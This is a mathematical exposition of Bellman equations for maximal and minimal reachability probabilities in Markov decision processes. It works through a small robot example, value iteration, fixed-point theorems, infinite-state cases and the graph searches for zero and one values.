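# Bellman equations for reachability probabilities in Markov decision processes

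## Markov decision processes, policies and the probability of reaching a target

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated decisions with random outcomes. At each step, the process is in one of a set of states. A controller picks one of the actions available in that state, and the process moves to a random next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Operations researchers use MDPs to schedule inspections and repairs, roboticists to plan movements with unreliable sensors and motors, and computer scientists to check communication protocols and programs that make random choices.

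A basic question about such a process is how likely it is to enter a given set of states, the target set, if the controller acts as well as possible. The target might represent a delivered message or a robot's arrival at a site. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, count reaching a target among the simplest objectives for an MDP, yet many harder ones, including long-run average reward, reduce to variants of it. The usual tool for finding the probability is a Bellman equation, a system with one equation per state that relates the state's value to the values of its possible next states.

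The theory of Markov decision processes began in the 1950s with problems about money. Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian decision process*, studied the long-run behaviour of a recurrence from a problem of replacing worn equipment. Bellman's general method for such problems was already called dynamic programming. In the same decade, according to Howard (2002), Howard helped the retailer Sears, Roebuck decide which customers should receive catalogues. The model had about 50 states and one transition per season, and the predicted gain was several million dollars a year. That work led Howard to policy iteration, which improves a whole plan of action step by step, and to a book on the method in 1960. The problem of reaching a goal, with no running costs or profits, came from gambling. Dubins and Savage, in *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965), treated a gambler who may stake any part of the current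 fortune on each bet and wants the best chance of reaching a fixed sum. Berry, Heath and Sudderth (1974), in *Red-and-Black with Unknown Win Probability*, extended the problem to a gambler who does not know the odds. Computer scientists arrived at the same mathematics when they tried to prove randomised programs correct. Baier, Hermanns and Katoen, in *The 10,000 Facets of MDP Model Checking*, date the seminal work, by Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, to the early 1990s, though Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, trace the first algorithms back to the 1980s.

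### The model and a small example

An MDP consists of a finite set S of states, a non-empty finite set A(s) of actions for each state s, and a probability distribution over next states for each state s and action a in A(s). P(s, a, t) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state t. Since every state has at least one action, the process can always take another step. A state where the process should stop has a single action, which leads back to the same state with probability 1.

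"Markov" means that P(s, a, t) does not depend on how the process got to s. The controller may still use the whole history when choosing an action.

Suppose a robot starts in room A and should reach a goal G. From A it can walk to room B, which always works, or jump for the goal, which succeeds with probability 0.4 and otherwise ends in a failure state F. From B it can return to A, which always works, or climb. Climbing reaches G with probability 0.3, ends in F with probability 0.3, and leaves the robot in B with probability 0.4. Once the robot reaches G or F, it stays there. The target set is T = {G}.

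| State | Action | to A | to B | to G | to F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | walk | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A | jump | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| B | return | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | climb | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| G | stay | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| F | stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

### Policies

The robot's probability of reaching G depends on what the controller does as well as on the table. A policy is a complete rule for the controller. Brázdil and colleagues define it as a function that takes the history so far (every state visited and every action taken, up to the current state) and returns a probability distribution over the actions available now. Other authors call a policy a scheduler, strategy or adversary.

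This definition can be restricted in two ways. A *memoryless* policy chooses an action based only on the current state. A *deterministic* policy never randomises. A policy with both properties assigns one action to each state. The robot has four such policies, since only A and B offer a choice and each offers two actions.

Many policies are not on that list. The controller could toss a fair coin in A and walk on heads, a policy that is memoryless but randomised. Or it could walk to B, climb once, and, if the robot is still in B, go back to A and jump. This policy is deterministic but needs memory, because the controller walks on the first visit to A and jumps on the second.

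### How a policy gives the target a probability

Fixing a policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, a process that moves from state to state by chance alone. For a memoryless policy, the chain has the same states as the MDP. Its probability of moving from s to t is the average of P(s, a, t) over the actions a, weighted by the probability that the policy chooses a in s. If the robot's policy is to walk in A and climb in B, the chain moves from A to B with probability 1, and from B to G, F and B with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4.

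A policy with memory may behave differently each time it visits the same state, so the standard approach is to make whole histories the states of the chain. From a history h that ends in state s, the chain moves to "h, then action a, then state t" with a probability equal to the policy's chance of taking a after h, multiplied by P(s, a, t). This chain has infinitely many states, but the definitions still apply. If the policy needs only finite memory, a finite chain is enough. *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, by Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, uses one whose states pair a memory setting with the latest action and state.

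The next step is to define the probability that the chain enters T at some time, with no deadline. This event is a set of infinite paths, and each infinite path typically has probability zero, so the construction starts from finite paths. The probability of a finite path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and the set of all infinite paths that begin with it gets the same probability. A standard theorem of measure theory extends these probabilities uniquely to every set built from such sets by complements and countable unions.

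The event of entering T is one of those sets. An infinite path enters T exactly when some finite beginning of it ends in T, and there are only countably many finite paths. To compute the probability, take the finite paths that end at their *first* entry into T. No infinite path can begin with two different ones, so nothing counts twice and the probabilities simply add up:

To calculate the probability of reaching T from s, take every finite path from s that reaches T for the first time at its last state, multiply the step probabilities along each path, and add the products.

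For the robot in room A, three policies show what this sum can look like.

*Jump at once.* Only one path enters G, straight from A, and it has probability 0.4. The sum has a single term.

*Walk to B, then climb until something happens.* The robot may reach G on the first climb, or stay in B once and reach it on the second, and so on without limit. The sum is

0.3 + 0.4 · 0.3 + 0.4² · 0.3 + … = 0.3 / (1 − 0.4) = 0.5.

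We can also find the answer more quickly. The climbing ends with probability 1, because the chance of still being in B after n climbs is 0.4ⁿ, which tends to zero. When it ends, G and F are equally likely, so the robot succeeds with probability 0.3/0.6 = 1/2.

If the robot walks back and forth between A and B forever, no path enters G, so the sum is empty and the probability of reaching G is 0. The robot never fails either.

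The policies with memory fall in between. Suppose the controller climbs at most k times, then returns to A and jumps. The first k climbs reach G with probability 0.5 · (1 − 0.4ᵏ). With probability 0.4ᵏ the robot is still in B, and the jump then succeeds with probability 0.4. The total is 0.5 − 0.1 · 0.4ᵏ, which is 0.46 for one climb, 0.484 for two and 0.4936 for three. Tossing a fair coin in A to choose between jumping and walking, and always climbing in B, gives 0.45, halfway between the values of the two policies it mixes.

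### The maximal and the minimal probability

The *maximal reachability probability* V(s) is the supremum, over all policies, of the probability of ever entering T from s. The *minimal reachability probability* is the corresponding infimum.

The robot's maximal probability of reaching G is 0.5 from both rooms, and the climbing policy achieves it. The robot can enter G only by a jump or a climb, and each of these is at least as likely to end in F as in G. So under any policy, including randomized policies and those with memory, the probability of reaching G is at most the probability of reaching F. The two probabilities add up to at most 1, so the probability of reaching G is at most 0.5.

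Whether someone wants the maximum or the minimum probability depends on what the actions represent. The designer of a controller chooses the actions, and wants the highest probability of success and a policy that achieves it. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a clear trend towards this use, for instance in planning for underwater vehicles that collect data from sensor networks, where the computed policies performed better than hand-designed ones in a real trial.

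A verifier does not control which actions are chosen. According to Forejt and colleagues, an action may represent a move by an unknown environment, the order in which parallel components run, or a detail that the designers have left open. The verifier wants a guarantee that holds whatever the choices are, and so considers the worst case. This is the minimal probability of reaching a good target, such as the delivery of a message, or the maximal probability of reaching a bad one. In computer security, the maximising policy can be an attack. One early study that Kwiatkowska and colleagues cite used MDPs to generate optimal sequences of interface calls for finding out a PIN.

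In the robot example, the minimal probability of reaching G is 0, because the controller can make the robot walk back and forth forever, and the maximal probability of reaching F is 0.6, by jumping. These do not sum to 1 because the robot may never reach either place. In general, the minimal probability of entering T is 1 minus the maximal probability of staying out of T forever. Staying out of T forever is called a safety objective in the literature.

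In a finite MDP, some memoryless deterministic policy achieves the maximal probability of reaching the target, and another achieves the minimal one. Brázdil and colleagues and Forejt and colleagues both rely on this classical fact. The supremum is therefore a maximum, and neither memory nor randomisation can improve on the best memoryless deterministic policy. Memory can still improve on some policies, as an example in Parker's lecture slides *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2011) shows. One action reaches the target with probability 0.3 and otherwise allows another try, while the other reaches it with probability 0.5 and allows no further tries. Policies that try the first action for zero, one or two rounds before switching to the second succeed with probability 0.5, 0.65 and 0.755. Waiting longer requires more memory and raises the probability, so no policy that eventually switches is optimal.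 The memoryless policy that always takes the first action attains the supremum of 1.

An optimal policy may not exist when an MDP has infinitely many states. For example, an MDP could have states numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, where in state n the controller can either move to state n + 1 or stop and succeed with probability 1 − 1/n. Waiting longer brings the probability of success arbitrarily close to 1, but no policy attains 1, because stopping in any state succeeds with probability less than 1 and never stopping fails. Ornstein proved in 1969 that memoryless deterministic policies still come arbitrarily close to the supremum in countably infinite MDPs. *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* (2022) takes this result as a starting point for games with an opponent.

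### Too many policies and too many paths

The definition of V(s) does not give a direct way to compute it. It ranges over infinitely many policies, and for each policy the probability is a sum over paths that can be arbitrarily long. The argument used for the robot relied on its particular numbers and would be inconclusive if a jump succeeded with probability 0.7.

By the theorem about memoryless deterministic policies, only finitely many policies need to be checked, and the robot has just four. In general, the number of such policies is the product of the numbers of actions in all the states. An MDP with 100 states and two actions in each has 2¹⁰⁰ of them, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and the models on which Forejt and colleagues compared algorithms had between 166,016 and 1,870,338 states.

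The Bellman equation removes the need to enumerate policies or paths. It has one unknown for each state, the state's value, which must equal the best average value of the next state over the available actions. In the robot example, G has value 1 and F has value 0, so only V(A) and V(B) remain to be found.

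## The Bellman recursion, with and without a limit on the number of steps

In the robot example, the Bellman equation is circular because the robot can walk from A to B and back, so V(A) depends on V(B) and V(B) depends on V(A). A limit on the number of steps removes this circularity. The best chance of success with four steps left depends only on the best chances with three steps left, which depend only on those with two steps left, and so on down to zero, where no decision remains.

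### Counting down the steps

The Bellman operator B takes a vector x, which holds one number x(t) for every state t, and returns another vector. It gives every target state the value 1. To every other state s it gives

B(x)(s) = max over actions a in A(s) of Σₜ P(s, a, t) · x(t),

the highest average value of the next state that any action offers. Let V₀ be the vector that is 1 on T and 0 everywhere else, and apply the operator again and again: V₁ = B(V₀), V₂ = B(V₁), and in general Vₖ₊₁ = B(Vₖ). Then Vₖ(s) is the highest probability, over all policies, of entering T from s within k steps.

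The proof is by induction on k. When k = 0 the process cannot move, so it succeeds with probability 1 from states in T and 0 from all others, which matches V₀. Now suppose the claim holds for k, and take a state s with k + 1 steps left. If s is in T, the process has already succeeded and both sides equal 1. If s is outside T, any policy first takes some action a, perhaps at random, and the process moves to a state t with k steps left. The rest of the policy is itself a policy starting in t, so by assumption it succeeds with probability at most Vₖ(t). The probability of success after action a is therefore at most Σₜ P(s, a, t) · Vₖ(t). Choosing the first action at random gives at most an average of these bounds, which cannot exceed the largest of them, B(Vₖ)(s). The controller can achieve this maximum by taking a maximising action and then following the best k-step policy from the state the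 process reaches.

This optimal policy chooses each action using only the current state and the number of steps left, and it never randomises. Operations researchers call the method backward induction because it works out the last decision first.

For the robot, the first four rounds look like this. F keeps the value 0 throughout and G the value 1.

| Steps left | A: walk | A: jump | V(A) | B: return | B: climb | V(B) |
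|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.4 | 0.468 | 0.468 |
| 4 | 0.468 | 0.4 | 0.468 | 0.42 | 0.4872 | 0.4872 |

Each row uses only the row above it. With three steps left in A, walking has value 0.42, the value of B with two steps left, while jumping has value 0.4 as always. With three steps left in B, climbing has value 0.3 + 0.4 · 0.42 = 0.468, since the climb may leave the robot in B with two steps left.

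So in A the robot should jump with one or two steps left and walk with three or more. With two steps left, walking leaves time for only one climb, which is worth less than a jump. In B the robot should always climb, though with two steps left climbing is better than returning to A and jumping by only 0.02.

A worked example by Forejt and colleagues has the same pattern. A system makes one routine move and then tries a task by either a risky or a safe procedure. The risky one succeeds or permanently fails with probability 0.5 each. The safe one succeeds with probability 0.3, permanently fails with probability 0.1 and otherwise returns the system to the start. At the choice between them, the risky procedure is better if only one or two steps remain, and the safe one is better if there are more, because there is then time for a second attempt. Without a step limit, repeating the safe procedure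 succeeds with probability 0.75.

### Long limits and no limit

No policy for the robot is best for every limit, since with two steps the only best first move from A is to jump and with three it is to walk. *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues, 2019) describes this as the normal situation, because an optimal policy for a fixed limit can depend heavily on the limit. The paper therefore studies which policies do well for all limits that are long enough. One policy *overtakes* another if, from some number of steps on, its probability of having reached the target is always strictly higher. Every policy that is optimal without a limit overtakes every policy that is not. For instance, walking and climbing overtakes jumping from A at three steps.

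Two policies can both be optimal without a limit and still differ in this respect. In one of their examples, action a succeeds with probability q, and after a failure every later step also succeeds with probability q. Action b succeeds with probability 1/2, but after a failure each later step succeeds with a probability p that is smaller than q. Both actions eventually lead to the target with probability 1. With p = 0.1 and q = 0.11, the probability of success within ten steps is 0.81 for b and 0.69 for a. Action b is also quicker on average, at 6 steps against about 9.1. Yet from 53 steps on, a is more likely to have succeeded, because the probability of not having succeeded is multiplied by 0.89 at each step under a and by 0.9 at each step after the first under b. A controller with a limit of 53 steps or more should therefore begin with a, even though it is slower on average.

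Sometimes, for every policy, some other policy overtakes it. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues describe a state where the ordinary action succeeds with probability 1/2 and otherwise allows another try. A special action succeeds with probability 3/4, but if it fails, success is impossible on the next step and has probability 1/2 on each step after that. Playing the special action once or the ordinary action twice leaves the same 1/4 chance of no success after two steps, so the special action helps only on the last step before the limit. A deterministic policy plays it at one fixed step or never, so it gains nothing under any longer limit, and a policy that chooses between the two actions by a coin toss at every step overtakes it. Another policy overtakes that one, and so on without end. If the transition probabilities are drawn at random, then with probability 1 one deterministic memoryless policy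 overtakes every other memoryless policy.

### The cost of an exact limit

The controller can find the best decisions for a limit of H steps by computing V₁, V₂ and so on up to V_H, one per round. This is quick for H = 4, but each extra binary digit in H doubles the number of rounds, so the work grows exponentially with the number of digits.

Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2018), in *On the Complexity of Value Iteration*, proved that no algorithm can avoid such growth on all inputs. They showed that it is EXPTIME-complete to decide, given an MDP, a starting state, an action and a limit H in binary notation, whether an optimal policy for H steps begins with that action. This means that an algorithm can solve the problem in time exponential in the length of the input, and that every other problem with that property reduces to it. Some of those problems provably need exponential time, so this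 one does too. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis knew in 1987 that exponential time is enough. They had also shown that the problem is P-complete when H is at most polynomial in the size of the MDP, so a computer can then solve it in polynomial time but probably cannot speed it up much by working in parallel. The exact complexity for larger limits stayed open for three decades.

To prove hardness, Balaji and colleagues use the recursion to simulate a machine that runs for exponentially many steps. They encode the machine's memory in a few very large numbers, which a short program updates in each round. After they remove the subtractions, the program uses only additions and maxima, and they can translate it into an MDP. Each variable becomes a state, a sum x + y becomes an action that leads to the states for x and y with probability 1/2 each, and a maximum becomes a choice between two actions.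 After i rounds, the value of a state is the value of its variable divided by 2ⁱ. Finding the best first action for a limit of H steps then amounts to comparing two variables after H rounds of the program.

Computing the values requires storing only the latest vector, but its exact entries can take a lot of memory. In the robot example, Vₖ(B) is 0.3, 0.42, 0.468, 0.4872, with one more decimal place in every round. A limit of one million takes 20 binary digits to write down, and the exact value for it has a million decimal places. There may also be no best policy that is short to describe and easy to evaluate. If there always were one, an algorithm could find it in polynomial memory by trying all such policies. By the result of Balaji and colleagues, polynomial memory would then suffice for every problem in EXPTIME, which few complexity theorists believe.

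Deciding whether some policy reaches the target *within* H steps with probability 1 takes polynomial time, but deciding whether some policy can be in the target after *exactly* H steps with probability 1 is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory. Balaji and colleagues left open how hard it is to decide whether any policy earns at least a given expected reward in H steps, with no condition on the first action. The problem is much easier without a step limit, because one action per state is then enough.

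### Removing the limit

The values in the robot's table rise towards 0.5, the answer for unlimited time. For state B, Vₖ(B) = 0.5 · (1 − 0.4ᵏ), and for state A, Vₖ(A) = Vₖ₋₁(B) when k ≥ 3. By a general theorem, the maximal reachability probability V is the limit of the Vₖ and the least fixed point of the operator B. So V solves x = B(x), and any other solution without negative entries is at least as large as V in every state.

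The values never fall as k grows, because a run that reaches T within k steps also reaches it within k + 1. They also never exceed 1, so they have a limit in every state.

This limit is V. For a fixed policy and starting state s, the probability of entering T within k steps rises with k to the probability of ever entering T, since a path that enters T does so after finitely many steps. V(s) is the supremum of these limits over all policies. For a fixed k, the supremum of the k-step probabilities over all policies is Vₖ(s), by the induction above, and the limit of the Vₖ(s) is their supremum over k. Both V(s) and the limit are therefore the supremum of the same probabilities over all policies and all k.

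The limit V satisfies the equation V = B(V). For every k, Vₖ₊₁(s) is the maximum, over finitely many actions, of a finite sum of terms P(s, a, t) · Vₖ(t). As k grows, each Vₖ(t) tends to V(t), so each sum tends to the same sum with V in place of Vₖ. The maximum of finitely many convergent sequences tends to the maximum of their limits, so Vₖ₊₁(s) tends to B(V)(s). It also tends to V(s), so V(s) = B(V)(s).

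Finally, let x be any solution with no negative entries. It is 1 on T, because B puts 1 there, and at least 0 elsewhere, so x ≥ V₀ in every state. B is monotone, meaning that larger inputs never give smaller outputs, because it only takes averages and maxima. Applying B to both sides of x ≥ V₀ therefore gives x = B(x) ≥ B(V₀) = V₁. Repeating this step gives x ≥ Vₖ for every k, so x is also at least as large as their limit V.

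Without the condition on negative entries, a solution can lie below the true values. The failure state F leads only to itself, so its equation is x(F) = x(F), which any number satisfies. With x(G) = 1, x(F) = −1 and x(A) = x(B) = 0, every equation of the robot example holds. In A the jump has value 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and the walk has value 0, and in B both actions have value 0. The recursion avoids this solution because V₀(F) = 0 and no later round changes that. There are also solutions above V, because the robot can walk back and forth forever.

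In the robot example, the Vₖ approach 0.5 without reaching it. Varonka and Watanabe (2025), in *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators*, studied when repeatedly applying B reaches the exact answer after finitely many rounds. For MDPs without end components, where the controller cannot stay forever inside a set of undecided states, they gave an algorithm that decides this for any starting vector that lies entirely below or entirely above the answer. Their proof uses the fact that, after enough rounds, only optimal actions attain the maximum. From then on, whether the iteration reaches the answer depends on which transitions are possible, not on their exact probabilities.

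### The Knaster–Tarski theorem

The proof above constructs the least fixed point from below. An older and more general argument, the Knaster–Tarski theorem, shows that it exists without constructing it. If every set of elements in an ordered collection has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound, then every monotone operator on that collection has a least and a greatest fixed point. The vectors with entries between 0 and 1 form such a collection, with x ≤ y if x(s) ≤ y(s) in every state s.

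The operator B has a least fixed point. A vector x is *safe* if B(x) ≤ x in every state. The vector of all ones is safe. Let m be the entrywise infimum of all safe vectors. For every safe x we have m ≤ x, so B(m) ≤ B(x) ≤ x because B is monotone. Thus B(m) is a lower bound on the safe vectors, which gives B(m) ≤ m, so m is safe. Applying B again gives B(B(m)) ≤ B(m), so B(m) is also safe and m ≤ B(m). Hence B(m) = m. Every fixed point is safe, so m is the least of them.

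The most useful consequence is that if B(x) ≤ x, then V ≤ x. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) call this fixed point induction in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*. If applying B once to a guessed vector raises no entry, the vector is an upper bound for every policy, including policies with unlimited memory. For the robot, suppose the guess is 0.5 in both rooms, 1 in G and 0 in F. Walking and returning are then worth 0.5, the jump 0.4 and the climb 0.3 + 0.4 · 0.5 = 0.5. No entry rises, so no policy does better than 0.5 from either room.

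The same check works for numbers for which comparing G with F gives no answer. Suppose the jump succeeds with probability 0.7 instead of 0.4, and we guess 0.7 in both rooms. Walking, returning and jumping are each worth 0.7, and climbing is worth 0.3 + 0.4 · 0.7 = 0.58, so 0.7 is an upper bound. The robot attains it by jumping from A and by returning to A from B. Chatterjee and colleagues use vectors of this kind as certificates. A large verification program may contain bugs or rounding errors, but it can output its vector together with its answer, and a small checker, which they have proved correct with a proof assistant, repeats the arithmetic.

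Fixed point induction has no comparable rule for lower bounds on V. If x ≤ B(x), the theorem implies only that x is at most the *greatest* fixed point, which may be far above V.

### Minimising over infinitely many actions

For the minimal probability of reaching T, a minimum replaces the maximum in B. The induction for a fixed number of steps works as before, with the inequalities reversed. Removing the limit on the number of steps is harder, because the argument with the infinite table no longer applies. The minimal probability is the infimum, over policies, of the row limits, whereas the recursion gives the limit of the column infima as k grows. The policy with the smallest entry may differ from column to column, so this limit can lie below the minimal probability.

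With infinitely many actions, the limit of the recursion can be smaller than the minimal probability of reaching the target. For example, suppose an opponent must choose a whole number n, after which the process waits for n steps and then enters the target. Every choice leads to the target, so the minimal probability of reaching it is 1. But for every k, the opponent can prevent the process from reaching the target within k steps by choosing n larger than k. The recursion therefore gives 0 at the starting state for every k, and its limit there is 0.

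This limit does not solve the Bellman equation. After the opponent has chosen n, the limit is 1 for every n. The equation therefore requires the value at the starting state to be the infimum over n, which is 1, but the limit is 0 there. Applying the operator once more to the limit replaces the 0 by 1 and gives the right answer.

Phalakarn, Tsai and Hasuo (2025), in *Widest Path Games and Maximality Inheritance in Bounded Value Iteration*, state the two theorems behind this difference. Kleene's theorem applies to continuous operators, meaning those for which applying the operator to the limit of a rising sequence of vectors gives the limit of the results. For these, the rounds k = 1, 2, 3, ..., starting from the all-zero vector, converge to the least fixed point. A theorem of Cousot and Cousot requires only that the operator be monotone, but the rounds may have to continue past infinity. The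 operator is then applied to the limit of all the finite rounds, and the rounds continue from there, with further limits taken where necessary, until the vector eventually stops changing. When the opponent chooses a delay, exactly one round is needed beyond the first limit.

If every state has finitely many actions, the ordinary recursion works for the minimum too. Let L be the limit of the values Vₖ that the minimising operator produces. In a state s outside T, some action a gives the minimum for infinitely many k, because there are only finitely many actions. Taking the limit over those k yields L(s) = Σₜ P(s, a, t) · L(t), and no other action gives a smaller sum, so L solves the minimising equation. A policy that always takes such an action in each state turns the process into a Markov chain. A chain is an MDP with one action per state, so its probability of reaching T is the least non-negative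 solution of its own equation. L is also a non-negative solution of that equation, so the policy reaches T from s with probability at most L(s). Every policy reaches T within k steps with probability at least Vₖ(s), so none can reach T with probability below L(s). The minimal probability is therefore L(s), and a memoryless deterministic policy attains it.

Infinitely many actions cause no such trouble for a maximising controller. *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* notes that an infinite choice of this kind can be encoded by finite ones. The controller walks along a ladder of states and at rung n either takes option n or climbs to the next rung. Climbing forever never reaches the target, so the ladder does not increase the maximal probability. For the opponent who must choose a delay, the same ladder would add the option of never choosing, and the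 minimal probability would drop from 1 to 0. The paper also gives a two-player game with infinite choice for the opponent in which policies with memory let the maximising player reach the target with probability as close to 1 as desired, while no memoryless policy, even a randomised one, comes within ε of the best value for any ε < 1.

A controller who tries to avoid the target faces a related problem even without an opponent. Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2017), in *Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs*, showed that with infinitely many actions, policies that come close to the minimum may need infinite memory. This can happen with a single undecided state, where action n enters the target with probability 2⁻ⁿ and otherwise leaves the process where it is. A controller who plays action 11, then 12, then 13 and so on enters the target with total probability below 2⁻¹⁰, and starting later in the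 list makes this probability as small as desired. A memoryless policy has the same positive probability of entering the target at every step, so it eventually does so with probability 1.

### Infinitely many states

For the maximum, the theorem still holds with infinitely many states, and V is still the least fixed point. The argument with the table does not assume finitely many states. The limit still solves the equation because the two suprema can be swapped and, by monotone convergence, the limit can be taken inside the infinite sums.

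The Bellman equation may have many solutions, of which the value is the least, even when there are no choices to make. Kiefer and colleagues recall the example of a gambler who wins one unit with probability 0.6 and loses one with probability 0.4 in every round. Let the target be ruin, and let x(n) be the value of holding n units. The equation is x(n) = 0.6 · x(n + 1) + 0.4 · x(n − 1) for n ≥ 1, with x(0) = 1. Both x(n) = 1 and x(n) = (2/3)ⁿ solve it, and the probability of ruin is the least solution, (2/3)ⁿ. This probability is positive for every n but comes arbitrarily close to 0, which cannot happen with finitely many states, since a finite set of positive values has a smallest member.

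An optimal policy may still not exist, as in the earlier example where stopping in state n succeeds with probability 1 − 1/n. With k steps, the best plan is to move on k − 1 times and then stop, so Vₖ(n) = 1 − 1/(n + k − 1). The limit is V(n) = 1 for every n, and it satisfies the Bellman equation. In every state only moving on attains the maximum, yet a controller who always moves on never succeeds. So choosing a maximizing action in every state does not guarantee a good policy, even when the value function is correct. The same problem occurs in finite processes where the controller can wait forever.

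Etessami, Stewart and Yannakakis (2015), in *Greatest Fixed Points of Probabilistic Min/Max Polynomial Equations*, found the same gap in branching Markov decision processes, where the state is a whole population. In every generation, the controller picks an action for each member, depending on its type, and a random set of offspring replaces that member. One intended application is tumour cells whose growth depends on a choice of drugs. The target is any population that contains a member of a particular type. They proved that sometimes no policy attains the supremum of the probability of reaching the target.

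This can happen with a supremum of 1/2 in a population with a single type of cell. The controller can either divide or convert each cell. A dividing cell leaves two cells with probability 2/3 and none with probability 1/3. A converting cell becomes the target type with probability 1/4 and dies otherwise. If a cell leads to success with probability r, then dividing it first leads to success with probability (2/3) · (1 − (1 − r)²), because at least one of its two independent offspring must succeed. The Bellman operator is no longer built from plain averages, but it is still monotone and continuous. Starting from 0, it produces 0.25, 0.292, 0.332, 0.369 and so on, converging to 1/2.

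The controller can come as close to 1/2 as desired but cannot attain it. If all cells keep dividing, the population dies out with probability 1/2 and otherwise grows without bound, so a controller who waits many generations and then converts every cell at once almost always succeeds if the population has survived. But a converting cell has value 1/4 and a dividing cell has value 1/2, so any conversion lowers the achievable probability, and a controller who never converts a cell never reaches the target.

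Etessami and colleagues also proved that the gap cannot occur when the supremum is 1. If dividing cells never died, the controller could convert one cell of each new pair and let the other divide again. This would allow infinitely many attempts, each with a 1/4 chance of success, so at least one would succeed with probability 1. In this example, no policy that treats cells of the same type alike, even a randomized one, reaches the target with probability 1.

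## Terminal values: which states are set to one, to zero, or to something between

Outside the target set T, the Bellman equation for reachability only takes averages and maxima, so every constant vector would solve it if no state had a fixed value. The operator removes some of this freedom by always giving target states the value 1. They keep this value even if the process can leave them, because the controller only has to enter T once.

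The failure state F still has no fixed value, since its equation V(F) = V(F) holds for any number f, and the choice of f changes the values of the rooms. Climbing until something happens ends in G or F with probability 0.5 each, so its value is 0.5 + 0.5f. Jumping has the value 0.4 + 0.6f, which is lower for every f below 1. The least solution with V(F) = f is therefore 0.5 + 0.5f in both rooms, which is the correct 0.5 only if f = 0. Repeating the recursion does not correct a wrong f, because every round copies it unchanged. For example, value iteration that starts with 0.5 in every state except G gives 0.75 for both rooms, however many rounds it runs.

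The value of F must be 0 because no policy reaches the target G from there. The same holds for every dead end, meaning any state with no path to G. Dead ends can be harder to spot than F because a process may keep moving among thousands of them, so a program has to search for them before it solves the equation.

### Searching for the value 0

For the maximal probability, the search works backwards from the target:

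1. Put all target states on a list.
2. Add every state that has at least one action with at least one possible successor on the list.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing.
4. The states that are not on the list are the dead ends. Set their values to 0.

In the robot example, the list starts with G. The first round adds rooms A and B, because a jump or a climb may reach G, but no round adds F.

For the minimal probability, step 2 uses "every action" instead of "at least one action". A state that stays off this list has an action whose possible successors are all off the list too. A controller who keeps choosing such actions never enters the target, so the minimal probability is 0. From a state on the list, every action may bring the process a step closer to the target, so every policy has a positive probability of reaching it.

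The robot can avoid G from A and B by walking back and forth, so neither room joins the second list, and the search sets A, B and F to 0. Setting only F to 0 would not be enough, because the minimising equation would still hold if A and B had the same value c, for any c between 0 and 0.4. Forejt and colleagues note that the minimising equation has a unique solution once all the zero states are set to 0. The maximising equation may still have several solutions, because the controller can wait forever in an end component.

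Chatterjee and colleagues express the search as an equation, so that a small program can check its result. Let r(s) be 0 on the target, and elsewhere 1 plus the smallest r among all possible successors under all actions. Then r(s) is the length of the shortest path from s to the target. For the failure state the equation is r(F) = 1 + r(F), which no finite number satisfies, so r(F) must be infinite. Adding 1 for each step removes the ambiguity in V(F) = V(F), and the equation for r has exactly one solution. For the minimal probability, the equation takes the largest value over the actions and, for each action, the smallest over its successors. Then r(A) = 1 + r(B) and r(B) = 1 + r(A), so r is infinite in both rooms, and their minimal probability is 0.

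### Searching for the value 1

A state outside the target can also have value exactly 1. To find the states where even the minimal probability is 1, an algorithm starts with the second search's list of states whose minimal probability is positive. It removes every non-target state that has an action with a possible successor outside the list, and repeats this until nothing changes. From the remaining states, no policy can reach a state with minimal probability 0 without first entering the target, so every policy enters the target with probability 1.

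For the maximal probability the search needs two nested loops:

1. Call every state a candidate.
2. Start a new list with the target states. Add a state if it has an action whose possible successors are all candidates and include at least one state already on the new list. Repeat until nothing joins.
3. If some candidate is missing from the new list, make the new list the set of candidates and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop. The candidates are the states with value 1.

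The condition that all successors are candidates prevents the controller from taking a risk it cannot undo. The other condition ensures that the process has a chance of getting closer to the target. In the robot example, A and B join the first new list by jumping and climbing, but F does not. In the next pass, the jump and the climb no longer count, because each may lead to F. Walking and returning avoid F, but they lead only to the other room, which is not on the list. Neither room can join, so only G has the value 1. Without the condition about getting closer, the search would wrongly keep A and B.

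Some states do pass this test in the original version of the worked example by Forejt and colleagues. There the safe procedure either succeeds or returns the system to its start. If a failure of the risky procedure is permanent, the first pass removes the failure state. In the next pass, the state where the procedure is chosen rejoins the list through the safe procedure, the start state rejoins after it, and the search stops. Both states have value 1, although no single attempt is certain to succeed. The search also gives an optimal policy for these states, which takes in each one the action by which that state joined the last list.

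Setting these states to 1 is optional, because the target alone is enough to fix their values. Forejt and colleagues recommend it because it reduces rounding errors and can speed up the computation. The verification tool PRISM runs all four searches before its numerical methods. It calls them Prob0A and Prob1E for the maximum, and Prob0E and Prob1A for the minimum, where A means "for all policies" and E means "for at least one policy". For example, Prob0A finds the states from which every policy has probability 0 of reaching the target.

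All four searches depend only on which transitions are possible, so they would give the same result if the robot's jump succeeded with probability 0.0001 instead of 0.4. They also avoid rounding errors. Ordinary 64-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ to 0, so a state that reaches the target with that probability could be mistaken for a dead end.

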